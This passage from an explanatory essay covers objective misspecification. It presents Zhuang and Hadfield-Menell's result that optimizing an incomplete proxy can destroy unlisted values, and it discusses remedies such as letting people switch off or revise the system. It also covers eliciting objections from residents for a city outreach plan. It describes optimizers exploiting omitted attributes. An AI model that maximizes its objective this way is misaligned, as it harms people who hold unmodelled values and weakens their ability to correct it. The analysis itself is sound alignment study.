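The second theorem gives two conditions under which this pushes people's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh all the gains. If the omitted attributes can fall only a little, the loss may be small.

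In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being count equally toward a website's total value. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is a loss if the site started with a higher total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and each eventually led to a loss.

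Robust optimization doesn't avoid this if every member of the set omits the same attribute. The first theorem covers any objective that rises continuously with each attribute it includes. The minimum of several such objectives is also such an objective, so the theorem applies to the worst case too. Even if the city included all of the infinitely many mixtures that put some weight on both v1 and v2, none of them would lower a plan's score for an uninvited visit. If extra visits improved health even slightly, a system free to design its own plans would keep adding visits until it ran out of staff. If the system can only choose among four fixed plans, the damage is limited, because the worst it can do is pick the most intrusive one.

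One remedy is for the robot to leave unchanged everything its objective does not mention. Any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement, but the designers must somehow protect attributes they have not thought of. Another remedy is to let people stop the robot or revise its objective at regular intervals. If the robot may move in the worst way possible, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, because it could destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot doesn't waste resources. People can then improve their situation step by step if they put the attributes they currently care about most into the objective and update it often enough. This requires the robot to change the world slowly relative to how fast people can react.

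### Asking people to object

The city can apply the same idea by showing residents a detailed plan and asking what is wrong with it. This can uncover a missing criterion, which more questions about the existing criteria would not do. For example, a resident shown a plan that sends nurses to every door might raise a concern about privacy. The council member's answers in an earlier section could not have revealed that concern, because they compared plans only by their scores for total health and gain to the worst off.

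An objection is most informative when it contradicts every member of the set. Suppose the set contains only v1 and v2, both of which rank T above no outreach, and some residents say they would rather have no outreach than T. No mixture of v1 and v2 can explain that preference. Either the residents expect different results from T than the designers predicted, or the set lacks a value they hold. A follow-up question can usually show which. A resident who prefers E to T, however, may hold v1, in which case the set needs no change.

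The city also needs to estimate how many objections it has missed. It can use the method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches. Suppose one group of residents raises 12 objections, another raises 10, and 5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 5 = 24. The two groups have raised 17 of these, so about 7 are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every objection is equally likely to come up. Groups with similar backgrounds will raise more of the same objections, which makes the list look more complete than it is, much as similar evaluators seem to confirm one another.

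People may also object strategically, since they can block a plan by claiming that it violates a value nobody had listed. The city can ask for reasons, check whether other residents share the concern and avoid giving any single objection an automatic veto. As with surveys and leaflets, staff, not the system, should write the descriptions of the plans. Some affected people, such as young children or future residents, may be unable to object, so someone else would have to speak for them. Other objections will arise only once the visits begin, so the city should start with a short trial and ask again before expanding the program.
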